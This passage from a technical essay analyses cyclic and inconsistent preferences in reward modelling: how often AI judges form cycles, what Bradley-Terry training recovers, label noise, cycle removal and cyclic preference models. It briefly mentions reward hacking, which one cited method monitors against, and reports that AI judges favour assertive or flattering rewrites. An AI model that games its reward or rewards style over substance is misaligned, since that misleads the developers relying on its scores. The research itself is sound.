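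### How often judgments of text form cycles

Papers on reward modelling often state that human feedback contains cycles but rarely report how many. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as "often present in heterogeneous human feedback", citing Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles and a 2024 paper by Munos and colleagues.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs a dataset of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, which scores responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. It creates the cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, response A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. The dataset is useful for testing whether a model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often a person produces them.

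Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed measuring each annotator's consistency by how often their choices among three texts are transitive. This avoids asking the same question twice. The score compares the annotator's rate of transitive triads, P(A), with the rate expected by chance, P(E):

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

A score of 1 means that every triad is transitive, and 0 means that the annotator does no better than chance. If annotators can report ties, 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive, so Amidei sets P(E), the rate expected by chance, at 0.48. This assumes that a random annotator reports a tie a third of the time. A random annotator who reported ties only a tenth of the time would be transitive in 67% of triads, so using 0.48 would make them look more consistent than they are.

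Under forced choice, where annotators cannot declare a tie, random clicking gives transitive preferences over three items 75% of the time, and Amidei considers transitivity an unsuitable measure. He suggests that this high chance rate may explain why Hui and Berberich found in 2017 that strict preferences were transitive across annotators but preferences with ties were not.

Amidei also warns that the measure is less appropriate for very general criteria, such as overall quality, because annotators may switch criteria from one pair to the next. Reward-model data often uses a general criterion like this.

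Amidei's paper contains only invented data. No study appears to report how often one person's choices among chatbot answers, or a group's majority choices, form a cycle. The available figures come from AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of people.

### Cycle rates for AI judges

Jahan and colleagues tested three AI judges on long answers to questions. They had each judge make every comparison three times and took the majority choice. GPT-4o's choices formed cycles 4.7% of the time, Llama 4's 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's 15.3%.

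They don't report how many triads they tested, or how many they excluded because the first two comparisons had already ruled out a cycle. Excluding such triads would greatly change what the rates mean.

First suppose that the rates are shares of all triads. For a judge with a strict ranking, we can set the false-cycle rate derived earlier, e(1 − e), equal to each reported rate and solve for the error rate e:

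e = (1 − √(1 − 4 × cycle rate)) / 2.

The rates might count only triads whose first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B is equally likely to be the judge's first, second or third choice, such a chain occurs in (1 + 2e(1 − e))/3 of triads. The false-cycle rate among them is 3e(1 − e)/(1 + 2e(1 − e)), so a much lower error rate e would be enough to produce the observed rates.

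| Judge | Reported cycle rate | Error rate needed, all triads | Error rate needed, chains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% | 14% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | 19% | 6% |

Random errors could therefore explain all three rates even if every judge had a perfectly consistent ranking. If the rates are shares of all triads, Amidei's formula with P(E) at 0.75 gives scores of 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for Llama 4 and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5, which would put Gemini 2.5 closer to random choice than to perfect consistency.

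The errors may not be random. Jahan and colleagues used the models' least random setting, and taking a majority of three would remove some of the remaining variation. A preference for whichever answer comes first could also cause cycles. Their illustration of a triad lists the pairs as A and B, B and C, then C and A. If they also showed the judges the answers in that order, a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle every time.

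Some evidence supports this explanation. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, Gemini's accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, while GPT-4o's barely changed. The judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to order, although three judges are too few to establish a pattern.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether AI judges are easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They had four open-weight models judge answers from MT-Bench and recorded which answer each model preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts.

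The rewritten answer moved ahead of the other answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The three styles had similar effects. A neutral rewrite, used as a control, would show how many preferences flip because of rewording alone.

Part of the difference may come from how often separate scores tie. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The judges reported a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately. Scores that always tie would be consistent but useless. However, these judges' separate scores still identified answers that broke the instructions, even when the worse answer sounded more assertive.

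A flipped preference in this experiment is a bias, but it doesn't violate either axiom. If the judge prefers x to y but prefers an assertive version of y to x, its choices fit an ordering with the assertive version first, x second and y last. A score can fit these choices perfectly and still reward the wrong quality.

The axioms also can't explain why the two methods give different results. When an annotator scores an answer separately, the menu contains only that answer, so it is always the one chosen.

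### The nearest thing to a test of menu effects

Tripathi and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments that come closer to Schenone's split, using two Llama 3 models to judge responses from UltraFeedback. In the first, they looked for triads in which A beat B and B beat C, but A didn't beat C. They found these in 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger one. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions, which fits Amidei's warning about general criteria.

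In the second experiment, the judges ranked A and B together with a third response, C, and then again with D in place of C. Tripathi and colleagues counted how often the order of A and B reversed. It did so more often when the judge read the third response first:

| Judge | Intransitive triads | Reversals, third response last | Reversals, third response first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | 10.5% | 17.0% |
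| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Only some of these reversals would violate Axiom ρ. If A ranks first in one set and B ranks first in the other, with no ties, the axiom fails because it would require A and B each to beat the other in a pair. But if C and D rank first, a reversal between A and B lower down doesn't affect what the judge would choose.

Noise could also produce reversals. If a judge gets the order of A and B wrong with probability e, independently each time, the order reverses with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the rate of false cycles. If the intransitivity rates are shares of all triads and come entirely from noise, reversals should occur in about 22% of cases for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both are higher than the observed rates, so the observed reversals would not be evidence of a menu effect.

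If the intransitivity rates instead count only triads in which A beat B and B beat C, the expected reversal rates are about 8% and 5%. The observed rates are all higher, so in that case a real menu effect could explain some of the reversals. Asking the judges to rank the same three responses twice would show how often they reverse A and B when the menu stays the same.

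## What reward models learn from inconsistent comparisons, and which remedies fit

A reward model trained on inconsistent comparisons still gives every response a score, with no error message, even when no set of scores could explain the annotators' choices. The meaning of those scores and the best remedy both depend on where the inconsistency came from.

### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

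Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model by making the log loss as small as possible. For each comparison, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss splits into a part that no choice of scores can change and a part that measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's true ones. If people choose x over y with probability p and the model predicts q, the distance for that pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

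p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The distance is zero when q equals p. Training minimises the average of these distances, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores matches every percentage, training will recover them given enough data. Otherwise, training finds the closest probabilities that scores can produce.

Take the cycle in which people choose x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time, and suppose each pair appears equally often. At the best fit, the model must predict as many wins for each response as it really has. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores predict exactly that, so the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts ½ for every pair. The distance, which is Dong and colleagues' agreement cost for this cycle, is

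(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats per comparison,

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

A developer can't determine this 0.057 from the training run, because the total loss is log 2, or about 0.693, the same as for an annotator who flips a coin every time. The reward model is also the same in both cases, and only repeated answers would show which annotator has definite preferences.

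When preferences are cyclic, the order of the scores can depend entirely on how often the developer happened to compare each pair. Suppose the developer compares x with y twice as often as the other pairs. The best fit then puts x first, z second and y third, with gaps of about 0.13. People still prefer z to x and y to z, so this ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs.

The way data is collected can also guarantee a good fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model always fits if the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources. So if a developer takes every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, some score will fit the data, whatever people would have chosen.

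### What happens when labels are wrong

Random slips are easier on a reward model than cycles are. If someone swaps a share s of the labels at random, a response that used to win with probability p now wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

If the share s of swapped labels is below one half, the favourite still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. With 30% of labels swapped, a response that won 88% of comparisons wins 65%, and its score gap falls from 2 to about 0.63.

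Wu found a similar pattern in trained reward models. Besides the choice blindness study, Wu made five versions of the 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs, with the winner and loser swapped in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

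The reward margin, the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, fell steadily as corruption increased. According to a fitted curve, it halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. A model that matched the choice probabilities exactly would lose half its margin by 25% corruption, so the swapped labels alone can't explain Gemma's figure.

Accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to 30% corruption and dropped to chance only at 50%.

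But the models changed more than their accuracy suggests. At 10% corruption, they reversed the clean model's preference on about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, since two models trained on the same labels with different random seeds also disagree on close pairs. The corrupted models also relied more on response length. Its correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption.

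Wu also swapped pairs chosen by margin instead of at random. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This may be because many other pairs reflect the same preference as a clear pair and can outweigh its wrong label, while little else in the data corrects a wrong label on a close pair. The test introduces more error than real indecision would, because it swaps every one of the chosen close pairs, while an annotator with no preference between two close answers picks the "wrong" one only half the time.

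To see how this affects the answers people would get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from the first N, and the clean reward model graded the pick. The more corrupted the labels, the less the picks improved as N grew. At 50% corruption, they were no better than random. The corrupted model's own score for its picks kept rising, as it would with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. Because the clean model did the grading, the experiment shows how the picks rate by that model's standard and doesn't directly test whether people would like them less.

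### Repeating questions and removing cycles

If the inconsistency is noise, the obvious remedy is to repeat the question and train on all the answers, not only the majority. Suppose an annotator picks x over y 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. A majority of five answers favours x about 88% of the time, so a model trained on majorities would rank x and y correctly but learn a gap of about 1.95, which makes the annotator's preference look almost twice as strong as it is.

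Repeating a comparison doesn't help with the systematic effects of wording and layout that Wu emphasises, so the developer also has to vary the presentation, for instance by swapping the order of the answers.

Another approach uses the cycles themselves to find the errors. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed combining several evaluators and then deleting comparisons until no cycle remains. Their evaluators were language models, not people. The method has three steps:

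1. Add up the evaluators' comparisons, so that each pair has a winner and a weight that shows how strongly the evaluators favoured it.
2. Remove the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle. Finding the exact set is too slow for large problems, so they use an approximation.
3. Rank each response by how many others it can reach through a chain of the remaining wins.

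This method provably recovers the true ordering with high probability if each evaluator's comparisons follow that ordering except for random errors, and each comparison has less than a 50% chance of being flipped. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluators. The proof assumes that a true ordering exists, so we can't use it to determine whether the cycles were errors.

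In the main experiment, evaluators chose the best of ten answers to each question across five benchmarks. Three small models together scored 54.87% on average without cycle removal and 56.05% with it. A single larger model improved from 53.07% to 55.02%, mostly on programming problems. Many of the benchmark questions have right or wrong answers, and comparisons based on correctness can't form a cycle, so deleting cycles is fairly safe there. But when people choose between a warm answer and a precise one, nobody can check whether the deleted comparison was a mistake.

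### Models that can represent a cycle

If the cycle is real, more labels will only confirm it, and the developer needs a model that can represent it. The general preference model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced in 2024, gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

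We can picture each response as an arrow on a flat surface. The log-odds that i beats j are then the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j. If the arrows for x, y and z point 120 degrees apart, each beats the next one round the circle. With arrows of length 0.89, each win has a probability of two thirds, so the model fits the earlier cycle exactly. If b is the same constant for every response, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with a as the score.

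On datasets made of cycles, the general preference model was right 100% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model between 50% and 63%. The Bradley–Terry result is better than it looks, because a model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right.

The 100% result also calls for caution because it comes from artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback's rating criteria, in datasets of only 216 to 363 examples each. The researchers trained for 50 passes through the data and tested on other comparisons from the same dataset. If every triple in a dataset is a cycle, a model that has seen A beat B and B beat C can learn to predict that C beats A, which would be wrong for most real triples.

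The paper also gives an example, with three answers (A, B and C) about the Mississippi Arts Center, meant to show that cycles arise when the criteria stay the same. But it explains the cycle by saying that "some evaluators" prefer B to C and others prefer C to A, which is disagreement between people. The ratings don't suggest a cycle either, since C scores higher than B on three of four criteria and at least as high as A on three of four.

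The two-number version can't represent a cycle together with a fourth answer that beats all three. To beat them all, the fourth arrow would need the other three within the half-circle ahead of it, but arrows that form a cycle go all the way round. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that four numbers are enough for some such cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that leaves no room for a winner. Its own model, from 2026, adds a separate score:

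log-odds that i beats j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic part.

The cyclic part is bounded, so an answer with a high enough score r can beat every answer in a cycle. In a test of this on artificial data, three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models first learned which answer was best, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model identified the best answer faster than the general preference model and was more accurate at the end.

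The gains on ordinary benchmarks are smaller. The table shows average accuracy on two tests of reward models, RewardBench and its successor. It gives the best result where the researchers tried several sizes.

| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2024 study, Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | |
| RewardBench, 2026 rerun, Gemma-2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
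| RewardBench, 2024 study, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | |
| RewardBench, 2026 rerun, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

In the rerun with Gemma, the general preference model's lead over the Bradley–Terry model fell from more than seven points to about one, mostly because the Bradley–Terry model did better. These benchmarks test whether a model ranks good answers above bad ones, which a single score per answer can do. A gain of a point or two therefore shows that the extra numbers help somehow, but not that people's preferences are cyclic.

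The size of the hybrid model's cyclic part is not a reliable measure of intransitivity. For it to be one, the arrows would have to average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single arrow, and the researchers accept that the cyclic part may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking. Even if the two were perfectly separated, an annotator with a strict ranking and the same error rate on every pair would still have a cyclic part.

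### Training a language model without a best answer

A cycle has no best answer, so the developer also has to decide what the language model should aim for. Suppose it currently writes x 80% of the time, and y and z 10% each. If the reward model gives all three the same score, training won't change these proportions, even though a person comparing z with an answer sampled from the model would prefer z about 62% of the time. Always writing z wouldn't help, because people prefer y to z. Methods based on game theory look for a mixture of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. In this example, the model would write each answer a third of the time.

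Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose another method, in which the language model repeatedly replaces its current answer with one that people tend to prefer. They measure how far preferences are from fitting a score by the best-fitting score's largest error on any pair. For the cycle of two-thirds majorities, that error is log 2. They prove that when the error is small, the first round gives nearly the same result as training on a score equal to each answer's average advantage over the model's original answers. The second round adds the cyclic remainder, and later rounds change little. So if real preferences are close to a score, one extra round would give developers most of the benefit of keeping the cycles.

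Experiments with trained language models give mixed results. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, language models trained with a small general preference model won 45.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after three rounds, against 42.1% with a Bradley–Terry model. But their answers were longer, and after a correction for length they won 36.1%, against 40.0%. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the hybrid model based on Gemma won 43.0% after the same correction, against 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With the version based on Llama, both won 40.6%. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the general preference model to train on newly generated answers at every step, with a monitor that adjusts the weight of each dimension to discourage reward hacking.

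### When the people or the menu cause the conflict

A cyclic model can also fit a cycle that comes from pooling annotators, but a separate score for each person can serve them better. Ana, Ben and Cara each had a consistent ranking, but their majority choices formed a cycle. A language model that writes the three answers equally often gives each person their favourite a third of the time. With separate scores, it could give all three their favourite every time.

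Separate scores require annotator identities. If the language model must give everyone the same answer, the developer also has to choose how much weight each group gets, because the weights can't be determined from the comparisons. With a single score, that choice is implicit.

None of these remedies corrects a menu effect. Repeats, cycle removal and cyclic models all work on pairs, and the annotator who disliked padding chooses consistently between pairs. This annotator always picks B from {A, B} and A from {A, B, C}. Suppose a developer trains one set of scores on equal numbers of these two choices. C never wins, so its score falls as low as training allows. A and B win equally often, so their scores end up equal. The model then gives A and B a probability of about one half each on both menus, although the annotator's choices are completely predictable.

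The simplest remedy is to collect choices in the format the product will use. If users will pick from three drafts, annotators should too, and A is the right answer, whereas B is right if users will see only two. Most chatbots show only one answer, so neither menu matches, and the developer has to decide which comparison comes closest to what a satisfied user would say.

The alternative is to let the score depend on the menu. One extra number that lowers B's score when C is also on offer would fit this annotator exactly. But a model that can adjust scores freely for each menu could fit any choices, so it would predict nothing about new menus. The developer needs a specific rule, such as a penalty for near-duplicates, and enough choices from larger menus to test it.

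### Changing the annotators instead of the model

Developers could also keep the preference model unchanged and try to get people to answer in ways that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. Players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short routes.

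A person could judge a route by the points collected so far, which the researchers call partial return, or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible play, which they call regret. A route that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal may do well by the first standard and badly by the second. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each route's partial return or regret. Both versions brought their choices closer to the intended standard.
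- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two and practised with feedback. This also worked for both standards.
- **Changing the question.** Only the wording of the question changed. This had a significant effect for some standards and settings but not others.

Developers can't show the numbers in practice, because they would need to know the reward already. They can train participants, but the training would have to carry over to new tasks. When participants trained on the driving game and then judged routes in a different game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring.

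One objection to training annotators is that it changes their feedback instead of measuring it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a preference, and that the underlying reward stays the same. This is true by design in their game, because they taught everyone the rewards. Nobody teaches annotators of chatbot answers the correct value of warmth or brevity, so a course on how to compare answers may replace their opinion with the developer's. In an extreme case, the course would tell everyone to pick the longer answer, and the reward model would fit the data perfectly but be useless because it rewarded only length.

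The experiment shows that feedback that conforms better to a standard doesn't guarantee a better reward model. People trained to use partial return gave answers that fitted that standard better than the untrained group's did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor play. The researchers could see this only because they knew the true rewards.

There is also no neutral way to ask annotators for a comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats annotators' judgments as survey answers, which always depend partly on the question. On that view, a developer who asks "Which answer is better?" also influences annotators, though less deliberately. A reasonable compromise is to give annotators instructions that match what users want, such as judging accuracy before style, and to keep an uninstructed group for comparison. If the instructions remove cycles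 but also change which answers win, they have done more than reduce noise.

### Noise to remove or structure to keep

Researchers disagree about what causes most cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, report cycles in 5% to 9% of evaluations by AI judges and attribute them mainly to random measurement error. They remove the cycles with a method similar to that of Hu and colleagues. If these rates are shares of triads, random errors on 5% to 10% of comparisons would be enough to produce them, but so would cyclic preferences.

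*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive but keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. It corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model. This check can't recognise a real cycle, because the trusted model gives each response a single score and so must contradict at least one comparison in every cycle. The method is more useful when it directs extra labelling to prompts where the comparisons are hard to put in order. These prompts often involve near-ties or disagreement between groups, which more labels could help to tell apart.

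Those who want to keep the cycles haven't measured how common real ones are either. Both sides could estimate this with the earlier test, asking the same annotators the same three questions again. At a 10% error rate, a recorded cycle reappears about 73% of the time if it is real, but only about 7% of the time if the true preference is an ordering. At that rate, a developer who finds that 20% of recorded cycles reappear could conclude that about a fifth of them were real. AI judges that give the same answer every time would need a different prompt or answer order in the second round.

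Until someone runs this test, developers have to weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose the cycle of two-thirds majorities is real, and the developer deletes the comparison in which z beats x. The reward model fits the remaining comparisons by scoring x higher than y by log 2, and y higher than z by the same amount. It therefore predicts that people choose x over z 80% of the time, when they actually do so only 33% of the time. Across the three pairs, the average distance from the true percentages is 0.17 nats, three times as large as when the developer keeps the cycle and the model scores all three answers equally.

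If the cycle is a random error, a model that can represent cycles may learn the error as a preference. A language model trained on it could then spread its answers over all three responses, even though one of them is best. A reward model that assigns scores has an advantage here because scores can't represent a cycle, so it has to rank the responses using what it has learned from similar answers to other prompts.

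The extra loss from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a cycle also grows with the size of the majorities. It is 0.057 nats per comparison for two-thirds majorities and 0.37 for 90% majorities. Strong cycles are also the easiest to confirm, because they reappear most often when comparisons are repeated. Developers could therefore start with a model that gives each response a single score, repeat the comparisons in triads that form cycles, and switch to a cyclic model only where the same cycle recurs within one person's answers.
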